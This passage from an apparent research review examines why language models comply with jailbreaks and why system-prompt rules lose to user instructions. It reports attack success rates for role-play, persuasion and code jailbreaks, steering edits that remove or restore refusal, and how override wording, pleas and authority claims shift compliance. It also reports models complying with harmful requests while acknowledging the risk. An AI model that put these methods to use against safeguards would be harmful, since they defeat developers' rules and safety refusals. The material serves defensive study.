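penalty = max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

It applies the same penalty to the opening of the reply and penalises both signals on harmless prompts. Other terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and to keep its ordinary behaviour. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. PAP is another version of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack, and DeepInception uses fictional scenarios.

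| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

Both models also refused fewer harmless requests than before on a standard test of over-refusal. Defence against CodeAttack improved least, as expected if the method strengthens existing signals, because CodeAttack leaves little of either signal.

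The results don't prove that a missing link between the two signals caused the problem. The penalty raises each signal separately, without making one depend on the other, so the model may have learned to produce more of both. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the penalty, already cut Llama's average success rate from 43.0% to 15.7%, compared with 9.2% for HARC. But it also made Llama refuse more than twice as many harmless requests, which HARC avoided. HARC's advantage may come partly from its term that preserves ordinary behaviour, which the simpler training also lacked.

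### Role-play under controlled conditions

The most detailed evidence on role-play comes from the matched requests of Chowdhury and colleagues. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another standard set.

The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play and 0% to 10.4% with it, depending on the model and the test set. The lowest figures without role-play are probably too low, because a phrase-matching program classified most of these replies. In separate runs on about half of the AdvBench requests, where another language model did most of the judging, Gemma refused 98.8% of the requests without role-play instead of 52.7%. Role-play reduced refusals just as sharply in those runs.

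The comparison has another flaw. In the original data, the plain prompts for Llama and the two Qwen models began with a system message telling the model it was a helpful assistant, but the role-play prompts had none. This mismatch could account for some of the difference. Gemma's format doesn't allow system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and role-play still reduced its refusals from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench.

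Inside the models, as the attention account's test on role-play showed, the contrast between the average states for harmful and harmless requests mostly survived at the words of the request but not at the answer-start position. The researchers measured this as

share kept = (role-play contrast · plain contrast) / (plain contrast · plain contrast)

The earlier figures covered the three models with enough data for a full comparison. Qwen3 was not among them because it refused nothing under role-play, which left no refusals to compare. It kept 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the answer-start position.

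The value at the answer-start position is low because the contrast both shrank and changed direction. In Llama, it shrank to 29% of its former length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with its old direction, giving a product of about 0.14. At the request, the contrast kept 99% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81.

Part of the scenario comes before the request and could have changed how the model represented the request. The small loss at the request suggests that these scenarios mostly didn't hide the harm. The comparison between the two positions is uneven by design, as noted earlier, but the difference also appears in other conditions. When role-play led a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to give a harmful answer, the model kept 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the answer-start position. Prompts written by other language models produced a similar split in the three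 smaller models.

The drop in contrast at the answer-start position is harder to interpret than its survival at the request. If Zhao and colleagues are right, states at the answer-start position mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Under role-play, the model usually answers both the harmful request and its harmless counterpart, so their states should look alike there whatever caused the compliance. A weak contrast could mean that the model is already set to answer, and only an intervention can show that losing the signal contributes to compliance.

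### Putting the signal back

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added the missing part of the contrast back at the answer-start position:

new state = old state + α × (plain contrast − role-play contrast)

At the best layer and strength, this restored refusal in 100% of the reversed cases in Llama, under every scenario and on both test sets. The rate was 76% to 100% in Gemma and 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5. The researchers also tried the opposite change on plain harmful requests, weakening or reversing the part of each state along the plain contrast. The models then complied with up to 96.8% of the requests they had refused.

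So the states at this position do influence the refusal. It is less certain that putting back exactly what role-play removed would be enough, because the best settings for Llama added 1.5 or 2 times the missing amount, and those for Gemma up to 3 times. A large enough push towards refusal can overcome almost anything, just as an exaggerated boost to a rule's attention can. The researchers also built and tested each edit on the same requests, so the success rates probably overstate how well the edits work. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusals on AdvBench by 99 to 100 points in two of the scenarios but by only 0.2 in the military one, at the only strength they tried.

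In a related set of edits, the researchers shifted the answer-start states towards their average without the scenario, computing the shift on one group of requests and testing it on another. With no persona in the prompt, harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Because the edit made Gemma refuse nearly everything, it did not selectively restore the model's recognition of harm.

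The three-head swap in Llama cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. That small rise is weak evidence that the swap is more precise, because the role-play had already left few useful replies to lose. Before the swap, only 14.3% of Llama's replies to the harmless requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off the subject. The judge labelled 31.4% of the replies harmful.

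It is also unclear what these heads respond to. The researchers guessed that they distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points, which is consistent with that guess. But copying them between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, by 12.5 points in one direction and 25 in the other. The test used only 32 pairs of requests.

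The researchers also tested whether the effect of the heads, and of the feed-forward layer involved in the closing instructions, passed through particular later parts of the model. They found no such pathway, because restoring those parts made no more difference than restoring comparable ones. They also don't claim that the heads work by restoring the measured contrast. The signal survives at the request, and the heads have a powerful effect at the answer-start position, but nobody has shown how one leads to the other.

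### When two ingredients do more together

The scenario and the closing instructions raised harmful compliance far more together than separately. The researchers tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and instructions under the same system message policy. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, harmful compliance was 13.9% with neither the scenario nor the instructions, 19.3% with the scenario, 26.4% with the instructions and 65.8% with both. If the two separate increases had added up, compliance with both would have been 31.8%.

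This result is consistent with the model weighing considerations against each other, because influences that add in log-odds don't add in percentage points, as the objective-conflict example showed. It doesn't show that the ingredients combine into something new, such as a fictional frame that switches off the safety check.

The simplest version of this argument fails here, because if every request started from the same log-odds, adding the two effects would give a compliance rate of 35%, not 65.8%. But without role-play, harmful compliance ranged from 0.5% for Gemma on AdvBench to 35.4% for Qwen2.5 on HarmBench, so the effects could still add in log-odds within each case even though they don't in the average.

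Suppose, for illustration, that the models always answer 14% of the requests, and that the log-odds of refusal start at 5 for the other 86%. The persona lowers them by 1.9, the scenario by 2.2 and the closing instructions by 3.2, and none of the three changes the effect of the others.

| Added to the request | Harmful compliance in the experiment | Harmful compliance in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
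| Nothing | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 38.9% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| All three | 80.2% | 92.2% |

The close match in the first five rows isn't evidence for the model, because it has five adjustable numbers. But the match does show that a large interaction in percentage points is compatible with addition inside each request. The last three rows are a fairer test, and the model misses them by 8 to 12 points. Assuming a more realistic spread of requests might improve the fit, or the ingredients might really interact. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it reports averages, not how close each request was to the threshold between refusal and compliance.

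Chowdhury and colleagues found that the interaction between scenario and instructions disappeared when a persona was added. Across all four models, it was +35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 with one. At least some of this shrinkage is expected if the effects add in log-odds, because compliance that is already high has less room to rise. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain. In the worst case, relabelling these and the unclassified replies could reverse the sign of either figure.

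The rate of harmful answers could rise without a fall in refusals. With the scenario and the persona, the models refused 23.6% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 50.5%. With the scenario and the closing instructions, they refused 23.7% and gave harmful answers to 65.8%. The instructions seem to have affected what the models wrote when they didn't refuse, which a refusal signal can't explain.

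### Does a readable signal amount to knowing?

A harm signal in a model's internal state might reflect something other than the request's harmfulness, such as alarming words. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against the alarming-words explanation, because requests that only sounded dangerous got low harmfulness scores even when the models refused them. The role-play study also helps, because it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that share their topic and form. However, nobody independently checked the harmless versions, and at least one was still harmful.

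The "Certainly" or "No" experiment shows more than a probe can. Changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's own answer about harm, so the model uses this information for at least one purpose. The harm signal may still affect that answer without affecting the decision to refuse, whereas people who know something is dangerous usually use that knowledge in both what they say and what they do. Kwon's pre-begun replies are an extreme case. A supplied phrase was enough to produce compliance, even though the harm signal at the end of the prompt was almost at full strength.

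Whether to call this knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but researchers could test whether the model can use the information by asking it, inside the same role-play, whether the request might cause harm. If it answers yes and then complies when asked to carry out the request, it can use the information. If it answers no, the harm signal at the words of the request may be something researchers can detect but the model cannot use by the time it replies.

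Models that write out their reasoning provide something close to this test. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-Doing* (2026), in which Qin and colleagues found that models in role-play can comply with harmful requests even when they acknowledge the safety risk in their reasoning. In these cases the model has put the harm into words that every later token can attend to, rather than only carrying a pattern that a probe detects, so hidden harm can't explain why it complies. The paper's subtitle borrows "moral disengagement", psychologists' term for the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn, but the term doesn't identify what produces the behaviour in a model.

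A written acknowledgement of risk may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Safety training exposes models to a lot of text that mentions risks, so a model could produce such a remark by repeating a learned pattern, with little effect on what follows. In the drug study, by contrast, compliance reportedly dropped sharply when a model's reasoning identified a persuasion tactic. Recognising that a user is being manipulative may lead to refusal more reliably than recognising that a request is dangerous, or the models in the two studies may differ.

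Reasoning did little to protect Qwen3 in the role-play study. Under role-play, it gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests with reasoning on, compared with 97.4% and 87.5% with reasoning off.

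## When a written instruction loses, was it unread or outranked?

A developer's ban on song lyrics is text in the prompt, so the popular explanation, that the model didn't attend to the rule, could be literally true. If a user talks the model into reciting a song, the model may have made almost no use of the ban's tokens, in which case the rule was effectively unread. Or the ban may have made a refusal more likely, but the user's message had a stronger effect in the other direction. In that case the user's message outranked the rule, although the developer is supposed to have more authority than the user.

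### The intended order of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every policy in the document and every instruction in a chat has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer and user. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules at the top, but other policies are defaults that a user can change by asking. For example, a user can't override the rule against helping with a bomb, but can generally override the default policy against abuse by asking the model to insult them.

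A ban on lyrics in a developer's system prompt takes priority over anything the user writes. A request that comes with a story about a dead grandmother has no more authority than a plain one, because both come from the user. The model should follow the spirit of a rule as well as its letter, which might allow a critic to quote two lines, but a user's bereavement hardly changes what the developer wanted.

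The order also covers safety refusals. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. The model should obey users and developers except in categories that require a refusal or a safe completion. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones at the same level, and then later ones take priority over earlier ones.

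In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to train models to follow this order. They generated artificial conflicts between instructions and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked source. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that this training made the model respect the hierarchy more often and resist instructions planted by attackers. OpenAI still describes the Model Spec as partly a target and says its production models don't fully reflect it.

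### How often the system prompt loses

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the order with rules that a program can check. They put one rule in the system prompt, such as writing at least ten sentences, and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as writing fewer than five. They tested six kinds of conflict on 100 everyday tasks, and swapped the rules so that each appeared in the system prompt.

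They also tried two remedies. The first was a sentence stating which rule should take priority. The second also labeled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" so that the sentence could refer to them.

| Model | Follows a rule on its own | Follows the system prompt in a conflict | With the priority stated | With the priority stated and the rules labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
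| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 33.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 44.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 36.6% | 71.4% |

The models could follow the rules, but that doesn't show whether they used the losing rule when two conflicted. The labels helped every model a good deal, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out which rule had priority. But the labels may also have helped by drawing attention to the rules they marked, so this evidence isn't decisive.

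Sometimes an instruction's rank may have had little to do with whether it lost. When two conflicting rules were both in the user's message and neither had priority, every model tended to use lower case rather than capitals, write more than ten sentences rather than fewer than five, and leave keywords out rather than include them. A system prompt instruction to write in capitals may therefore lose because of the model's existing tendency toward lower case.

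In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of conflicts, including instructions hidden in tool output and attempts to make the model reveal a password. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9% without layered instructions to 70.0% in conflicts, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 92.3% to 14.0%. Stating the whole order of priority in the system prompt raised the Llama score only to 17.1%. That statement is more general than the one Geng and colleagues used, and the model still has to work out which text it applies to.

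The strictness of the user's wording affected models' scores when it shouldn't have. In one task, the system prompt asked for the verbs in a passage and the user asked for something else, such as a translation. Making only the user's instruction stricter lowered the average score across models from 31.8 to 9.3.

### Position, role and label

The models in those two studies date from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies also test which features of a system prompt make it win or lose. A system prompt comes first, has its own role in the chat format, and often has wording that labels it as policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these three features separately in 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 set-ups and almost 1.9 million replies. The conflicts were harmless, such as which tool to call or how to format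 a field name. The percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the instructions.

Models followed the earlier of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when each had its own message. Simple attention decay can't explain this, because it would favour the later line in both cases. The result also differs from the order OpenAI reportedly wants for instructions at the same level. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the earlier of two lines in one message about three quarters of the time.

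In most models, the developer's policy usually lost when it came first in the system message and a conflicting line came later. It won 6% to 17% of the time in the Qwen 3 models, 12% to 42% in the newer Qwen 3.5 models, and 63% and 76% in the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to respect the hierarchy. The gpt-oss figures leave out replies in which the model took no action, which were common. As a share of all usable replies, they drop to 35% and 51%.

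Laddha and colleagues then sent the same policy either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message, with the policy first in both cases. For format tasks, the system role helped gpt-oss by 11 to 14 percentage points. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, it hurt every model, by 6 to 49 points. This drop may come from the tool definitions, which the chat formats put in the same system message, rather than from the role itself. Format tasks, which have no tools, didn't show the drop.

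Moving the policy after the competing line raised its success in the Qwen 3 models by 20 to 48 points. The wording stayed the same, so a rule can lose because of its position, even when the model can read it elsewhere in the prompt.

### Forty-one conflicts in eight models

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural test like these with measurements inside the models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions on language, format, style and content, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English. They put each instruction in a pair in the system prompt in turn. When there was no conflict, each of the eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time on average. When there was a conflict, the rate at which they followed the system prompt ranged from 10%, in Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%.

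A low rate could mean that a model ignores the system role, or that it would have preferred the user's instruction anyway. The researchers therefore added a same-channel control, which puts both instructions in a single user message. They then calculated

authority effect = share following the system prompt in a conflict − share following the first instruction in the control

If a model follows an instruction 40% of the time in the control and 60% of the time when the instruction moves to the system prompt, the authority effect is +0.20. The eight models fell into three groups.

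| Group | Models and authority effects |
|---|---|
| The system prompt adds authority | Gemma-4-31B +0.45, gpt-oss-20b +0.20, Gemma-4-E4B +0.19 |
| Almost no difference | Gemma-3-27B +0.02, Gemma-4-E2B −0.03 |
| The system prompt does worse than the control | Qwen2.5-7B −0.15, Llama-3.3-70B −0.26, Llama-3.1-8B −0.29 |

Gemma-3-27B's result has a simple explanation, because its chat format has no system role and pastes the developer's text into the user's message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the last group "anti-hierarchy", but the label may be unfair because their control puts both instructions in one message, while the real conflict uses two. Laddha and colleagues found that splitting two lines between messages lowers the earlier line's share by 20 to 61 points even when neither line is in the system message. If the Llamas behave similarly, the split alone could produce a negative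 score, and the positive scores in the first group would understate the effect of the system role.

The researchers also put different wording around the instructions. When the user's message included an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, the two Llamas followed the system prompt 2% of the time or less. In the wording closest to an emotional appeal, the user pleaded that the request was really important to them. Gemma-4-31B followed the system prompt at a high rate with every wording, including the plea. So system prompts are weak only in particular models, and training can apparently do a lot to strengthen them.

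### Reading the winner before the reply

Balp-Straffon and colleagues next trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's internal states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best probe reached 97% balanced accuracy in predicting whether the system or user instruction would win, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on system wins and on user wins.

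Some conflicts nearly always go one way, though, so a better baseline than guessing is a classifier given only the type of conflict, the wrappers and which instruction was in the system prompt. That classifier scored 80%, so the internal states seem to add 17 points. The gains were similar in Qwen2.5-7B (95% against 75%) and gpt-oss-20b (93% against 77%).

The 80% baseline may be too low. That classifier adds up a separate weight for each feature, so it can't learn that a feature matters differently in different conflicts. Suppose a model always prefers plain English to JSON and bullets to numbers, whoever asks. If JSON is the first instruction in one pair and bullets is the first in the other, then putting the first instruction in the system prompt makes the system prompt lose one conflict and win the other. The classifier can get at most three of the four cases right, whereas a lookup table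 would get all four. Some of the 17 points could come from ordinary preferences like these.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. Just before a reply begins, the model's state should contain information about its first words. If the probe can detect that the model is about to write JSON and who asked for JSON, it can tell which instruction the model will follow without detecting the rule that decided between them. It could therefore score 97% even if the losing instruction had left no trace in the model's state. In the two models where the researchers checked this, probes trained on one category of conflict did little better than chance on others (50% and 56% on average), so there is little evidence of a general signal for "the system prompt wins".

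### The most accurate direction steers poorly

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then changed the model's internal states to test whether this would change which side of a conflict it followed. They used four conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, present or past tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe for each conflict, averaged the four probes' directions, and added the average to the model's states in one layer as it wrote.

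At the best strength, the share of replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent replies. This restriction was necessary because one of the other directions appeared to reach 27.6% while 98.3% of its output was repetitive loops.

The direction that separated the two outcomes most accurately in that layer reached only 15.6% and made the model refuse and repeat itself. A small example shows how the best direction for reading a signal can be a bad one for changing it. Suppose a state has two numbers, x = signal + noise and y = noise. Subtracting y from x cancels the noise and leaves exactly the signal. But if the model only uses x, half of a push along the x − y direction goes into changing y, which may do nothing useful or disrupt something else.

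Even the successful direction may not represent "obey the system prompt". Steering raised compliance above 65% for lists and greetings whichever instruction the system prompt contained, which a fixed preference for one format couldn't produce. But in the JSON conflict, the steered model usually obeyed a system prompt that asked for plain English and almost never obeyed one that asked for JSON, so steering seems to have made it write plain English no matter who had asked for it. The tense conflict was similarly lopsided. The researchers also tested the direction only on the four conflicts used to build it, so we can't tell whether it would work on others.

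### Social cues against the system role

Authority can also come from the wording of a message. In some tests, the user's message attributes opposite rules to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of professionals. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of conflict for the same three models.

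| Model | Follows the system prompt over the user | Follows the executive | Follows the expert source | Follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 42.5% | 54.8% | 52.4% |

Models evidently obey a rule more often when the user's message attributes it to an executive than when it comes from the system prompt, which developers rely on. But they followed the favoured source only about half the time at best. Some of the remaining replies followed neither rule, so the table doesn't show how much more often the executive's rule won than the intern's. The executive's and intern's rules also shared one message, while the system prompt and the user's rule were in separate messages, which could explain part of the gap.

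The effect extends to factual answers. Laddha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" backing a wrong answer to a trivia question overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. Attributing a request to a famous expert also raised compliance in the drug study. If a story contains a claim of authority, that claim may raise compliance more than the story's emotion does.

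Zeng examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles the two kinds of conflict, using an expanded set of 120,000 prompts. Probes could predict the outcome of both by about the tenth of the model's 32 layers, somewhat earlier and more accurately for conflicts involving the system prompt. The directions the probes learned for executives, experts and majorities resembled one another, but those for system prompts were quite different. The model therefore doesn't appear to have a single internal scale of authority on which system prompts rank too low.

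### Traces of the losing rule

To tell whether a losing instruction was unread or outranked, we need evidence of whether the model read it. Some replies contain that evidence. When the system prompt asked for the verbs in a passage and the user asked for a Spanish translation, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish, so it must have read both instructions. In the IHEval tasks of this type, Zhang and colleagues found that 61% of failures followed only the user's instruction, while 37% did both tasks, blended them, or attempted the system's task badly. When the conflict was about format rules, however, 87% of failures followed only the user's instruction.

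Sometimes a model points out that two instructions conflict and then follows the wrong one. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B acknowledged the conflict in 20.3% of its replies, and in those replies it followed the user more often than the system prompt (37.7% against 30.7%). The two GPT-4o models almost never followed the user after acknowledging a conflict, although they often followed neither instruction. Most models rarely acknowledge a conflict, but that doesn't mean they missed the instruction they failed to follow.

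Zeng measured how much the attention output from each rule favoured the first word of the reply. The system prompt's rule and the user's rule had opposite effects on that word in 25.6% of prompts, and the majority's rule and the minority's rule did so in 16.4%. In those prompts, both rules affected the choice and one outweighed the other.

Zeng also reports that in these opposed cases the system prompt's rule won only about 11% of the time, compared with about 72% for the majority. The table describes these as shares of all prompts, but its other figures rule that out. These numbers are less trustworthy because the method divides each contribution by the sum of the two. If the system's rule contributes −3 and the user's contributes 1, the sum is −2 and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The system's rule then appears to win, even though its contribution to the chosen word was negative.

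V-Steer, a method Zeng and colleagues developed in 2026, provides the best evidence that losing rules are still usable. It finds the attention heads where the user's rule contributes more to the first word than the system prompt's rule does, and in those heads it multiplies the transformed content of the system's rule by 3.5 and that of the user's rule by 0.25. Unlike an attention boost, this doesn't take attention away from other tokens. Compliance with the system prompt rose from under 18% to between 70% and 92% in the three models.

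Because this test weakens the user's rule, it partly measures what happens when there is hardly any conflict. But a variant that amplified the whole system message and left the user's message at full strength still raised compliance in Llama 3.1 8B from 6.8% to 42.5%, with a small loss on a general knowledge test. The states at the system prompt's tokens therefore already contained a usable version of the rule, but it had too little effect on the answer to override the user's rule.

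That rules out only the most literal meaning of "unread", since the heads could still have attended too little to the rule, making its contribution small. In one failed example, these researchers found that attention was concentrated on the user's rule, especially in later layers, as the attention account predicts. One example is weak evidence, and heads may attend to an instruction because the model is already about to follow it. As with the attention boosts, a large artificial increase can also fix a failure that had another cause.

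### From format rules to lyrics

Most of the conflicts tested in these studies concern format, language or style, and none involves a ban on copyrighted text. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to safety rules. A ban on lyrics differs from a format rule in at least two ways. The user usually just asks for something the ban forbids, rather than stating a conflicting rule. The model may also have been trained to refuse such requests.

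The password tasks in IHEval are probably the closest comparison, because they also tell the model to withhold text from a persistent user. GPT-4o kept the password safe 96.7% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so only 25.2% of the time. Laddha and colleagues included tasks in which a policy forbade a harmless action and others about the order of steps. Across these two kinds of task combined, putting the policy in the real developer message improved gpt-oss's results by 19 to 26 points. Both results suggest that models trained on the hierarchy can follow a prohibition fairly well, though neither involves a sad story.

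A simple experiment on lyrics could go a long way without looking inside the model. Replace the ban with a neutral sentence of the same length, and compare how often the model refuses:

influence of the ban = log-odds of refusal with the ban − log-odds of refusal with the neutral sentence

In this invented example, a story lowers the refusal rate from 98% to 27%, and the ban is in the prompt each time.

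| Prompt | Refusal with the neutral sentence | Refusal with the ban | Influence of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27% (log-odds −1) | 98% (log-odds 4) | 5 |
| Story that outweighs the ban | 0.2% (log-odds −6) | 27% (log-odds −1) | 5 |
| Story that cancels the ban | 27% (log-odds −1) | 27% (log-odds −1) | 0 |

Testing only prompts that contain the ban can't distinguish the two explanations. In the second row, the ban has as much influence as before, but the story has a stronger influence in the opposite direction. In the third, the ban no longer affects the answer. That could be because the model no longer attends to it, or because the story leads the model to treat the ban as inapplicable. Separating those two causes would require measuring how much of the ban's content reaches the position where the answer starts, and then restoring whatever the story had removed.
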